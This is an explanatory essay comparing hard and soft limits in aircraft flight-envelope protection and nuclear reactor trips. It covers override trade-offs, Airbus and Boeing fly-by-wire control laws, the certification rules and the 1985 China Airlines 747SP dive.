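# Hard and Soft Limits on Human Control: Aircraft Flight Protections and Reactor Trips

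## Hard limits, soft limits and automatic trips

Aircraft and nuclear power plants have automatic safety systems that act when their sensors indicate danger, without waiting for the person in charge. Occasionally these systems conflict with what that person wants, as when a pilot pulls back on the stick and the flight computers keep the nose down, or when operators want to stop a pump that an automatic signal has just started. Engineers have to decide whether the person or the system should prevail while they are designing the machine, and they have not all made the same choice. Airbus builds airliners whose limits the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners resist a pilot who tries to exceed the limits, but then allow it. A nuclear reactor's trip system shuts the reactor down whether or not the operators agree.

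An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, angle of attack, bank angle and load factor within which its designers meant it to fly. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, above which the wing stalls and loses lift, regardless of engine power. Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g. It is 1 g in level flight and higher in a steep turn or a pull out of a dive, and too high a load factor will bend or break the structure. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of those surfaces, so designers can write limits into the software.

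A reactor trip, also called a scram, stops the chain reaction that heats a nuclear reactor within seconds by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons. The fuel still needs cooling water afterward because its radioactive products keep decaying and giving off heat. Safety injection automatically pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor. A reactor that has tripped and has cooling is in a safe state, meaning operators can leave it in that condition with low risk. An aircraft has no such state until it is on the ground, and this difference affects how much harm a mistaken intervention can do.

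An operator cannot exceed a hard limit while the system works normally, but can push through a soft limit, which the system signals or resists. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), a committee study from the Air Line Pilots Association, the North American pilots' union, uses the same distinction. Airbus's computers prevent the pilot from stalling, over-banking, over-stressing or over-speeding the aircraft. On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavier and warnings sound, but the pilot can still do any of these things. Young, Stanton and Harris point out in *Driving automation* (2007) that both kinds of system use similar sensors and control devices, and differ in who has the "power of veto". They also suspect that hard and soft are ends of a continuum.

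### Starting, stopping and switching off

"Final authority" covers three separate powers. A person or an automatic system must be able to start a protective action. A person may also be able to stop the action once it is under way, and may be able to switch the system off so that it cannot act again.

A crew may be able to resist an automatic action without being able to switch it off. The stick pusher, for example, automatically pushes the control column forward when an aircraft nears a stall. The Air Line Pilots Association reports that crews could not disable the device on some early designs, so if it was faulty they could only keep pulling back on the column. The Embraer 145 has a button on the control yoke that disengages the pusher, and the Canadair CRJ has a switch beside the captain's knee.

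Fly-by-wire airliners differ in the same respect. A Boeing 777 pilot can push through a limit or shut off the primary flight computers with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. The union's committee found no comparable switch on the Airbus. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings (1991) noted that Airbus A320 pilots could get past the aircraft's limits by turning off parts of the flight control computer system, a much less direct route.

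Designers sometimes also prevent operators from starting an action. In 1993 an A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway and aquaplaned. Its logic required weight on both main wheels to register a landing, and until then it locked out reverse thrust and the wing panels that help slow the aircraft. The pilots could not brake when they wanted to, and by the time the wheels carried enough weight, there was too little runway left. Two people died. Airbus later changed the logic but, as of 1999, had not added a manual override.

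Either the operators or the automatic system can trip a reactor, and nobody reverses the control rods partway through. Operators have more control over safety injection because they can stop it once the pumps are running.

Operators can also have a power and not manage to use it. In 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected go-around power, which set the automatic system to abandon the landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot in that mode and pushed on the controls to descend, while the autopilot trimmed the tail the other way. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Young and colleagues describe the cause as a mismatch of intent. The crew tried to overpower the autopilot when they needed to cancel its go-around mode.

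### What each error costs

A safety system can fail its operator by taking protective action when none is needed (a false intervention) or by not taking it when it is needed (a missed intervention). An override lets people cancel false interventions, but it also lets them cancel correct ones, which then become missed interventions.

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the trade-off. In 100,000 flights, an aircraft comes close to a real stall 100 times, and its protection acts every time. Bad sensor data also trigger the protection on 10 flights when nothing is wrong. A stall counts as 100 units of harm, and an uninterrupted false intervention counts as 10.

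Without an override, the total harm is 100 units, all from the 10 false interventions. With an override, pilots under stress wrongly cancel the protection in 20 of the 100 real cases, which causes 2,000 units of harm. They rightly cancel 8 of the 10 false interventions, and the other two cause 20 units. The override therefore raises the total harm from 100 to 2,020 units. The table keeps the harm from each false intervention and each wrongly cancelled protection the same, and varies how reliable the sensors and pilots are.

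| False interventions | Wrong overrides, of 100 real dangers | Right overrides, share of false interventions | Harm without override | Harm with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 100 | 2,020 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40% | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 100 | 110 |

The override helps when the sensors are poor, unless the pilots also have poor judgment. Even pilots who almost never make a mistake do slightly worse than the machine if its sensors are good.

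The general rule is short. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real once the system has acted, *w* the chance that the operator wrongly cancels a needed action, and *r* the chance that the operator rightly cancels an unneeded one. Let *M* be the cost of a missed intervention and *F* the cost of a false one. Denying the override lowers expected harm when

*p* × *w* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *F*.

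The left side is the harm that wrong overrides cause, and the right side is the harm that correct ones prevent. For the pilots in the table's first two rows, the two sides are equal at 250 false interventions for every 100 real dangers. If a false intervention is as deadly as a stall, the number falls to 25. Since real danger is rare, *p* can be low even when the sensors are seldom wrong.

The reasoning is a variant of the expected-value method that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The method requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

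The sensors that give the protection false readings may also feed the pilot's instruments, in which case *r* falls just when the pilot needs it to be high. A soft limit also changes *w*, because having to pull much harder than usual will catch a slip or an absent-minded input. It may do little to stop a frightened pilot who is already pulling with full strength.

A related calculation concerns the computer's power to start an action. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) considered a driver who has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning requires the same recognition and also a response from the driver, so it cannot work more often than automatic braking. As an illustration, if each recognition succeeds 95%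 of the time and the driver responds to 80% of warnings, automatic braking works in about 90% of cases and a warning in about 72%.

On a safe road, the warning and the automatic braking go off equally often, but a false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while false emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. Waiting for more data would reduce false alarms but leave a driver who relies on the warning less time to react, so delay suits automatic braking better.

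### The case for the person in charge

Billings took it as an axiom that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and argued that whoever has that responsibility must keep the authority to carry it out. Billings concluded that the pilot must be involved in the operation, have the information to stay involved, and be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. Billings thought hard limits violate these principles because they put designers in "ultimate command" of an aircraft they are not flying.

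Billings worried, for example, about a type of electronic engine controller that protected an engine by cutting it to idle if it detected an overspeed, whether or not the other engines were still running. Pilots could not lock this feature out, so it could take away the aircraft's last source of thrust.

Pilots' unions can cite a US rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), which makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. The rule also lets the pilot depart from the regulations in an emergency that requires immediate action. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this power to that of captains in the days of sail.

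The rule supports the premise about responsibility, but it does not require manufacturers to provide an override, and US airlines operate Airbus aircraft under it. Pilots have also never had unlimited control. The Air Line Pilots Association concedes that even conventional controls have mechanical stops.

The union's stronger argument is that forbidding an override assumes the designer has thought of every contingency, and that a designer who tries to eliminate pilot error may only replace it with design error. Its examples include Warsaw and the F-16 fighter, which General Dynamics built with hard limits. F-16 pilots met a deep stall that the company's models had not predicted, and the limits left them too little control to recover. Until a manual override became available, they could only eject. The designers of the Airbus A300 had assumed that it would never roll faster than 40 degrees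 a second and programmed its displays to reset above that rate, so the crew temporarily lost all of them during an upset. The union also had a report from Boeing's director of flight test that lightning had welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes, the sensors on which stall protection depends.

These cases show that unforeseen situations happen, but not how often they happen compared with how often a pilot would misuse an override. The rule above requires both frequencies. Billings admitted that such emergencies are too rare to give much empirical support to either side. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Billings cited an airliner that had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, but the Airbus limit of 67 degrees would have allowed that turn. Billings therefore qualified the guideline, saying that designers should not rule out an override without "truly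 compelling reasons".

### The case for the limit

Designers of hard limits reply that operators make mistakes too, and that engineers can predict how people will err under stress. Young and colleagues give the example of a pilot who hears a collision warning, panics, and pulls back hard without adding thrust. A conventional aircraft would soon stall, but an Airbus automatically applies all available thrust and climbs without stalling.

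One predictable error is doing too little. Few airline pilots have ever flown to their aircraft's load limit, and most airliners have no instrument that displays g. The Air Line Pilots Association notes that fear of over-stressing the aircraft can delay a recovery or make it too gentle. A pilot who knows that the computers will hold the limit can pull the stick all the way back immediately. In that situation, a hard limit may give the pilot more usable performance, and in that sense more authority, than unrestricted controls would.

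Inagaki and Sheridan also start from responsibility but conclude that a machine may sometimes have to take control without asking, even within a philosophy that puts the human first. People miss things, misread what they see, or fail to anticipate what comes next, and even someone who understands the situation perfectly may not have time to act. If no human could have responded in time, they argue, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely because the operator formally held all the authority.

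The case for a hard limit is weaker when the right action varies with circumstances. Young and colleagues think hard protection suits functions such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to the physics of the vehicle and work the same way whatever the driver's reason for braking. They are warier of devices that automatically hold a car to the speed limit, although other researchers have claimed that these could prevent up to 37% of injury accidents. A driver who meets an oncoming car halfway through overtaking may need to speed up, and the device would treat this as ordinary speeding. The driver would not have time to use an override switch. The objection to a soft version, in which the accelerator pedal stiffens above the limit, was that drivers could simply press harder.

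Young and colleagues prefer automation that works as a member of the crew and shows clearly what it is going to do. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) reports that this has become the prevailing view among human-factors researchers. Better communication should make disagreements rarer, but it does not settle whether the crew or the automation has final authority when they still disagree.

The Air Line Pilots Association eventually proposed combining hard limits that a pilot can reach quickly and without fear with a button that removes them in an emergency. The computers could still start a protective action, but the pilot could deliberately stop it. A button is hard to press by accident, so slips would matter less than with a soft limit. The combination would not protect against a pilot who is mistakenly sure that the computers are wrong.

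## How Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire limits work

Suppose an airliner is descending toward a ridge when its ground-proximity warning sounds, and the pilot pulls the controls all the way back and holds them there. On an Airbus A330 or a Boeing 777, the computers respond by moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. The two designs treat the pull differently even before either aircraft is near a limit. *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, a review by Niedermeier and Lambregts, engineers at the German Aerospace Center and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces much of the difference between the two makers' limits to this basic control design.

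### A full pull in an Airbus

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a small spring-loaded lever beside the seat. When its systems are working properly, the aircraft is in normal law, the control mode with all the protections. In this mode, the stick mainly commands a load factor, and the computers move the elevators until the aircraft produces it. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers hold about 1 g, which keeps the aircraft roughly on its current path. They also trim the aircraft by moving the larger horizontal stabilizer so that the elevators can return to neutral.

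Engineers call the quantity that the computers control C-star. In its original form, from the 1960s,

C-star = Δ*n* + (*V*₀ / *g*) × *q*,

where Δ*n* is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, *q* is the rate at which the nose is pitching, in radians per second, *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and *V*₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. In a steady pull-up at speed *V*, Δ*n* is itself equal to (*V* / *g*) × *q*, so the two terms match at 240 knots. Pitch rate counts for more below that speed and load factor for more above it. Airbus uses a variant in which the weight on pitch rate changes with airspeed.

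At high speed, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back reaches the load-factor limit first. The A330's computers allow between −1 g and +2.5 g with the flaps and slats retracted, and between 0 g and +2 g with them extended. *CS 25.143 General* (2020), part of the current certification standard of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), makes these the narrowest ranges that a load-factor limiter may allow in its normal mode, except that the 2.5 g limit may fall gradually to 2.25 g above the maximum operating speed. Whether a pilot could ever need more than 2.5 g is disputed.

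At low speed the wing cannot produce enough lift for the aircraft to reach 2.5 g, and a different limit applies. When the angle of attack reaches a threshold called alpha-protection, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor. A neutral stick holds the alpha-protection angle, and a stick held fully back holds alpha-max, the largest angle that the computers allow. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that alpha-max is generally below the angle at which the wing produces the most lift, so the pilot cannot use the wing's full lift. Airbus sets the thresholds from flight tests in which its crews deliberately stall the aircraft, hundreds of times for a new type (Airbus, 2023).

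Speed determines which limit a full pull reaches first. At a fixed angle of attack, lift grows with the square of speed, so the wing can produce at most about (*V* / *V*₁)² g at speed *V*, where *V*₁ is the slowest speed at which it can hold the aircraft in level flight at alpha-max. If *V*₁ is 160 knots, a full pull at 200 knots gives about 1.6 g, and the wing can reach 2.5 g only above about 253 knots. The pilot does not have to know this, because a full pull gives the most that the computers allow at either speed. In Airbus's recommended escape from terrain, as the Air Line Pilots Association describes it, the pilot therefore only has to pull the stick fully back and select full thrust, and the speed brakes retract automatically.

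A slow aircraft can still sink when its wing is held just short of a stall, so Airbus has a third threshold, alpha-floor. At this threshold, the automatic thrust system commands full go-around power regardless of where the pilot has set the thrust levers. The pilot can cancel this command, unlike the limit on angle of attack, by disconnecting the automatic thrust.

Alpha-protection and alpha-floor can activate even when nobody is pulling back on the stick. In 2000, turbulence triggered both on an A340 cruising at 36,000 feet over the North Atlantic. The pilots did not touch the stick for 18 seconds, so the computers held the alpha-protection angle, and with full thrust the aircraft climbed at up to 6,000 feet a minute. It reached 38,400 feet and came dangerously close to an A330 flying at 37,000. A slight forward push would have restored ordinary control, but Niedermeier and Lambregts report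 that the crew received no sound or message indicating that the protection was active, and that the change was hard to see in turbulence.

Normal law also limits pitch, bank angle and speed. The computers keep the A330's nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and the upper limit falls to 25 degrees at low speed. They limit the bank angle to 67 degrees, which is close to the angle at which a level turn requires 2.5 g. If the pilot lets go of the stick at more than 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. Above the maximum operating speed, which for the A330 is 330 knots or Mach 0.86, the computers raise the nose and gradually take away the pilot's ability to push it down.

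These flight-mode rules apply until about 100 feet above the ground on landing, according to *Flight Control Laws* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library. Below that height, the stick moves the elevators more directly, but the limit on angle of attack stays in force. Code7700's pilot's guide, *Airbus Control Laws*, explains that the computers also add a nose-down tendency so that the pilot has to pull back to land, as in an older aircraft.

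### When the Airbus limits fall away

Airbus says that the protections keep working after any single system failure, but that the aircraft may lose some or all of them after certain multiple failures. Faults in two air data units can cause this, as can a flameout of both engines on an A330. The computers then switch from normal law to alternate law, or to direct law after more serious failures.

Alternate law keeps the load-factor limit but loses the pitch limit and alpha-floor, and some failures also remove the bank limit. In place of the hard limit on angle of attack, the aircraft usually has a stall warning and a function that lowers the nose as it slows toward a stall, which the pilot can overcome by pulling back. A similar function raises the nose at high speed, and the pilot can overcome it too. An A330 in alternate law therefore has soft limits at both ends of its speed range. It may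 lose these too if the computers have lost reliable airspeed data, as happened to an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

In direct law, the position of the stick sets the position of the elevators. No protection remains, and the pilot has to trim by hand.

The computers also remove most protections if the aircraft is already far outside its flight envelope, perhaps after a violent upset. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a guide for Airbus crews, lists the thresholds as 125 degrees of bank, 50 degrees nose-up or 30 degrees nose-down, with others for speed and angle of attack. Beyond any of these, only the load-factor limit remains, and automatic trim stops.

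Since 2020, Airbus has upgraded its fly-by-wire family so that more alerts and protections remain available in alternate law. This makes the hard limits more dependable, and it also means that more of them still constrain the pilot after a given set of failures.

The control law may be one reason Airbus crews have no single switch to direct law. A conventional aircraft has speed stability, which means that if it slows below its trimmed speed, the nose drops and it speeds up again. Airbus's C-star law removes this stability because the computers hold the flight path and let the speed drift. An Airbus therefore could not meet the ordinary certification rule for speed stability, and the manufacturer had to use the protections to restore stability at the edges of the flight envelope. A switch that removed only the protections would leave the aircraft with no natural tendency to recover its speed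 and no limit to stop the speed from drifting too far.

A switch to direct law would avoid that problem, but the aircraft would then handle in a way unfamiliar to the crew during an emergency. In one simulator study that Niedermeier and Lambregts review, the evaluation pilots expected such a change to be harder for crews used to flying without speed stability than for other crews, mostly because they would have to relearn how to trim. The crew of an A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008 made no manual trim input after their aircraft dropped into direct law. These difficulties don't show that an override would be a mistake, but an override for an Airbus would need more engineering than a button that disconnects a limiter.

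Losing stall protection is also more serious with these control laws than it sounds. A stalled wing loses lift, so the aircraft no longer produces the load factor the pilot has asked for. The computers respond by adding more nose-up elevator, and the automatic trim then moves the stabilizer the same way. If the pilot keeps pulling, both surfaces can reach their nose-up stops. Pushing forward may not bring the nose down at once, because the pilot's command first has to cancel the nose-up command the computers have accumulated. Niedermeier and Lambregts think this could make recovery from a full stall difficult even for test pilots, under both Airbus's and Boeing's control laws.

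### The same pull in a Boeing

The pilot of a 777 or 787 has a conventional control column and wheel. Motors and springs produce the forces that the pilot feels, since no cable runs to the elevators in normal operation. Boeing starts from C-star and subtracts a term for speed:

C-star-U = C-star − *K* × (*V* − *V*ref).

Here *V*ref is a reference speed that the pilot sets with trim switches on the wheel, and *K* is a small constant. If the aircraft is slower than the reference speed, the computers lower the nose until the aircraft speeds up. Pulling the column back therefore commands a load factor at first, much as in an Airbus. Over a longer period it commands a lower speed, and the pilot has to keep pulling to hold that speed.

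As the 777 in the example slows, the pilot can relieve some of this force by trimming to a lower reference speed, but the computers do not allow a reference below a minimum maneuvering speed. Below that speed, the pilot has to physically hold the column back. Close to the stall, each further inch of movement takes more force than the last, and the automatic stabilizer trim stops. A stick shaker then vibrates the column. If the automatic throttle is armed but inactive, it normally activates and adds thrust, though not in every mode. If the pilot keeps pulling despite all this, the aircraft will stall.

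At high speed, no load-factor limiter restricts the same pull. The Air Line Pilots Association reports that the rising force is a 777 pilot's only cue that the aircraft has reached or passed its g limit. Control force is an older safeguard. European certification guidance accepts a 50-pound pull as enough to keep pilots of conventional aircraft from accidentally overstressing the structure. For comparison, EASA allows at most 75 pounds in handling tests for a brief two-handed pull, and 10 pounds for a sustained one.

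A Boeing pilot is therefore supposed to control the pitch rather than pull all the way back and wait. As of 1999, the 777 procedure for escaping terrain was to apply maximum thrust, raise the nose to 20 degrees, and stay at or below the pitch at which the stick shaker comes on intermittently. A marker on the display shows this pitch. Flying to the marker is easier than the equivalent maneuver in an older aircraft, but it still takes some skill.

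The remaining protections work similarly. When the 777 banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back toward level, but the pilot can hold the bank by applying more force. Above the maximum operating speed, the pilot must keep pushing forward to maintain the speed and cannot trim that force away.

| | Airbus A330, normal law | Boeing 777, normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Full back stick holds alpha-max | Rising force and stick shaker; pilot can stall the aircraft |
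| Load factor | −1 to +2.5 g; 0 to +2 g with flaps | Column force only |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | No limit |
| Bank | 67° | Wheel resists beyond about 35° |
| Overspeed | Computers raise the nose | Pilot must keep pushing |
| Low-speed thrust | Full power at alpha-floor | Automatic throttle wakes up in most modes |

The 777 also has two backup modes, secondary and direct, without these protections. Multiple failures can lead to either mode, and the pilot can select direct mode with the guarded switch that disconnects the primary flight computers. A Boeing crew probably has less to adjust to in these modes than an Airbus crew would after a similar change. Boeing pilots are used to trimming, and the switches on the wheel still work, but they move the stabilizer instead of setting a reference speed.

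### Exceptions on both sides

Contrary to a popular summary, Boeing computers sometimes overrule the pilot, and Airbus computers do not always do so. An Airbus pilot faces the full set of hard limits only in normal law, can cancel alpha-floor, and gets whatever maneuver the stick commands inside the envelope.

Boeing's computers can add thrust or turn the control wheel against a steep bank on their own. They also enforce at least one hard limit, because pilots cannot set the 777's trim speed below the minimum. The 737 MAX is not a fly-by-wire airliner, but its MCAS software could repeatedly move the stabilizer against the pilots' wishes.

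Engine thrust is a clearer case, with a hard limit on the Boeing 777 and a soft one on the McDonnell Douglas MD-90. The Air Line Pilots Association found that one of the engines available for the 777-200 could produce up to about 84,600 pounds of thrust, but that Boeing set the controller to whichever lower rating the customer had bought. The crew could not use the extra thrust, even to avoid hitting the ground. MD-90 pilots could push the throttles through a bar and get over 30,000 pounds from engines normally rated at 25,000 or 28,000. Airlines could also impose a hard limit themselves, and at least one A319 operator capped its engines at 22,000 pounds each when the aircraft was certified for 23,500.

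"Hard" and "soft" are therefore better as descriptions of a particular limit in a particular mode than of a manufacturer.

### Why the makers chose differently

Airbus' *Flight Crew Training Manual* (2007) for the A330 and A340 gives three reasons for how normal law behaves at the limits: the pilot has full authority to reach the aircraft's maximum performance, can react instinctively in an emergency, and is less likely to overcontrol or overstress the aircraft. Elsewhere Airbus compares the protections to anti-lock brakes. Billings and the pilots' union also based their arguments on the pilot's authority, but they meant the authority to exceed the designer's limit, whereas Airbus means the ability to reach it quickly. "Maximum performance" in the manual must mean the maximum the computers allow, because alpha-max is normally below the angle of attack at which the wing produces its greatest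 lift.

Boeing chose its design mainly because it wanted the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, to operate like its earlier, mechanically controlled aircraft. The C-star-U control law keeps a recognizable trim speed and, as on those aircraft, requires pilots to pull harder as the aircraft slows. It could also meet the existing certification rules on speed stability, so Boeing, unlike Airbus, did not need hard limits to make up for a lack of that stability. Each company then kept its first design on later models so that pilots could move between them easily, which helps to explain why the two designs still differ after decades of experience.

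Pilot trials have not shown that either control law is better. Niedermeier and Lambregts review three sets of studies. In the first, pilots controlled the flight path slightly better without speed stability. In the second, pilots had no clear preference but controlled airspeed less well without speed stability. Pilots in the third came to prefer flying without it because they had less work to do, although some said that having to trim kept them involved.

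The sidestick may also have limited Airbus's options. Boeing's soft limits depend on the pilot feeling a force build up over a long movement of the column, but a sidestick is held in one hand and moves only a short way. The Air Line Pilots Association cites research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, suggesting that force limits, or forces that rise more steeply, do not work well on controls with such small movements. The union concluded that Airbus "may have had no choice" but to use hard limits. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because the research was unpublished and one of its two sponsors was Airbus's competitor.

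The hardware of the time also mattered, because a stick held by a plain spring and damper feels the same at every speed and cannot become heavier near a limit. *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, by Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, describes a system that would let the pilot feel the limits through the stick. If such sticks prove practical, a manufacturer could combine a sidestick with soft limits, or use stick force to warn the pilot before a hard limit. How heavy a sidestick should be is unsettled. When an FAA advisory group proposed numerical force limits for sidesticks in 2017, three members objected that too little data supported them.

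### Newer aircraft and the rules

US safety officials and the industry have endorsed envelope protection without choosing between hard and soft limits. In its *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003), the Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team, a government and industry group, called such protection the most effective way to prevent future loss-of-control accidents. It recommended in SE040 that new designs protect against low speed or high angle of attack, uneven thrust and excessive bank, "using hard or soft limits". Load factor was not on the list. The team left regulators, manufacturers and operators to decide which characteristics were acceptable. Because the technology did not yet exist for turboprops, it asked their makers only to come as close to this protection as they could.

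The measure cost only an estimated $70,000 because it consisted largely of writing to manufacturers to ask what they intended to do. It was also slow to take effect, since new designs take many years to become a large part of the world's fleet. SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) records that Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier all agreed to include envelope protection in future designs.

Those designs do not fit neatly into two groups. Embraer's E-170 and E-190 have a simple form of fly-by-wire that keeps conventional handling. Its later Legacy 450 and 500 business jets have sidesticks and computers that limit angle of attack, load factor, bank, pitch and speed, much as an Airbus does. The A220, which Bombardier designed before Airbus took over the program, and China's C919 also have sidesticks and envelope protection, but having a sidestick does not prove that every limit is hard. Boeing kept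 the column for the 777X. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2019) for the 777-9, the first version of the 777X, concern the crew's awareness of control surface positions and do not specify hard or soft limits.

Since the late 1980s, regulators have approved fly-by-wire protections one aircraft type at a time through special conditions, which are extra rules for features that the general rules do not cover. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) concluded that the intended level of safety had stayed fairly consistent, but the detailed requirements differed between aircraft and between authorities. The committee's working group, which included Airbus, Boeing and the pilots' union, proposed a common standard with parallel routes for conventional and protected aircraft. Its members agreed on the general direction but not on how reliable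 a limiter has to be. Two opposed including any failure rate for load-factor limiting in the regulation, while another wanted a specific number.

The proposed standard would restrict how far a hard limit can go. Protections must not "unduly limit" the aircraft's maneuvering, interfere with maneuvers required in an emergency, or hinder recovery if the aircraft ends up outside its envelope. If the aircraft is well outside its envelope, the accompanying guidance allows it either to respond conventionally to large pilot inputs or to recover automatically whatever the pilot does. In comments on a narrower rule about load factor, recorded in EASA's *ESF-B25.143-01 Issue 01* (2021), Boeing asked the agency to apply the full set of requirements. EASA declined to include them in that rule but said it would consider the proposal when it next revised its general rules.

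## Would more than 2.5 g save an aircraft? The 1985 China Airlines dive and the 1999 flight tests

An Airbus pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets at most 2.5 g, even at speeds where the wing could produce more. Pilots who objected to this limit in the 1990s cited a Boeing 747SP that China Airlines nearly lost over the Pacific on February 19, 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g as it fell six miles, and everyone on board survived.

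### The fall of Flight 006

Flight 006 was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles, flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet, when it entered light turbulence. An automatic system reduced thrust to hold the speed and then increased it again. The outboard engine on the right wing did not respond, and a minute and a half later it flamed out. The uneven thrust from the other three engines pushed the nose to the right.

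Pilots normally counter such a push with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot turned the control wheel further left until it reached its limit of 22.9 degrees, about a minute after the flameout. The aircraft then began to roll slowly to the right. The captain was watching the airspeed fall and did not notice. Another minute later, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand. By then the aircraft had banked 64 degrees.

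In the next 33 seconds it fell more than 10,000 feet, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and rolled through a full circle. The investigators concluded that the pilots had become disoriented in cloud and did not believe their attitude instruments, which were probably working. The captain pulled back hard, and the flight recorder registered 4.8 g at about 30,600 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. The airspeed later dropped to as little as 54 knots. At about 11,000 feet the aircraft came out of the cloud and the captain saw the horizon. The crew leveled off at about 9,500 feet.

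The air loads had torn off the outer 10 or 11 feet of the left horizontal stabilizer, along with its outboard elevator, and a similar piece on the right. They had broken the landing gear's locks and doors, cut a hydraulic line and permanently bent the wingtips upward by two or three inches. Two people were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both times the crew had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight.

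### Two readings of the recovery

Ron Rogers, the A320 captain who chaired the pilots' union committee on aircraft design, thought the case showed why a crew may need to exceed the design limit. If computers had held the 747 to 2.5 g, it might have hit the sea with its structure intact, killing everyone on board. Rogers thought a pilot should be able to damage the aircraft to avoid a crash.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued in reply that an Airbus A340 would never have entered the dive (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*). As the speed fell, its low-speed protection would have disconnected the automatic altitude hold, and the aircraft would have descended to regain speed. Airbus aimed to keep aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g.

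Lauber's answer fits this accident well. The 747 slowed for more than two minutes before it fell, and low-speed protection is designed to stop that kind of slowing. The flight recorder shows that the autopilot stayed engaged for a minute after it reached its limit, hiding the problem until the captain switched it off, although Evans wrote that it disconnected itself at the limit.

However, other things can also put an aircraft into a dive, such as severe wake turbulence. Rogers gave this example and pointed out that Airbus must have expected some upsets because it wrote a special control law for abnormal attitudes. Under that law, an Airbus in a dive as steep as Flight 006's would have lost the protections meant to prevent the dive and kept only the g limit, which lengthens the recovery.

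The pilots' reading also has a difficulty, because both heavy pulls came at high altitude, the first peaking 30,000 feet above the sea and the second 19,000 feet. A 2.5 g limit would not have restricted the final recovery, because the aircraft was flying too slowly for its wing to produce even 2.5 g. The investigators put the 747's stall speed at about 155 knots. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the wing could produce at most about 1.3 g at 180 knots, the captain's estimate of the speed on leaving the cloud, and about 2 g at the 221 knots recorded near the bottom.

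The limit could still have mattered earlier. With gentler pulls, the aircraft would have been faster and lower by the time the captain saw the horizon, and it might not have had enough height left to recover. But a disoriented pilot was pulling nearly 5 g with 30,000 feet of height left, and the limit might equally have prevented the damage to the tail. The recorder lost too much data in the dive to show which effect would have been larger.

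### How much height extra g saves

A simple calculation gives a better idea of what the limit costs. When a pilot pulls out of a dive at speed *V* and load factor *n*, the flight path curves upward at a rate of (*g* / *V*) × (*n* − cos γ), where γ is the angle of the dive. Meanwhile the aircraft descends at *V* × sin γ. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the height lost for each small change in angle, and adding these up from the start of the pull to level flight gives

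height lost = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)].

Certification rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the 2.5 g design limit, or 3.75 g, without failing. An aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 180 meters per second (about 350 knots) loses about 283 meters of altitude at 2.5 g and 157 meters at 3.75 g. The difference is about 126 meters, or 410 feet.

| Dive angle | Height lost at 2.5 g | Height lost at 3.75 g | Height saved |
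|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 33 m | 18 m | 15 m |
| 30° | 283 m | 157 m | 126 m |
| 60° | 950 m | 552 m | 398 m |

The formula assumes that the speed is constant and that the full load factor arrives at once. In a real dive the aircraft usually speeds up, and the height lost grows with the square of the speed, so a lower limit may add more to the height lost than the formula predicts. In a simulated Boeing 727 upset that the Air Line Pilots Association described, the recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g, used more than 5,000 feet of height and ended less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a 2.5 g limit, the aircraft might have crashed.

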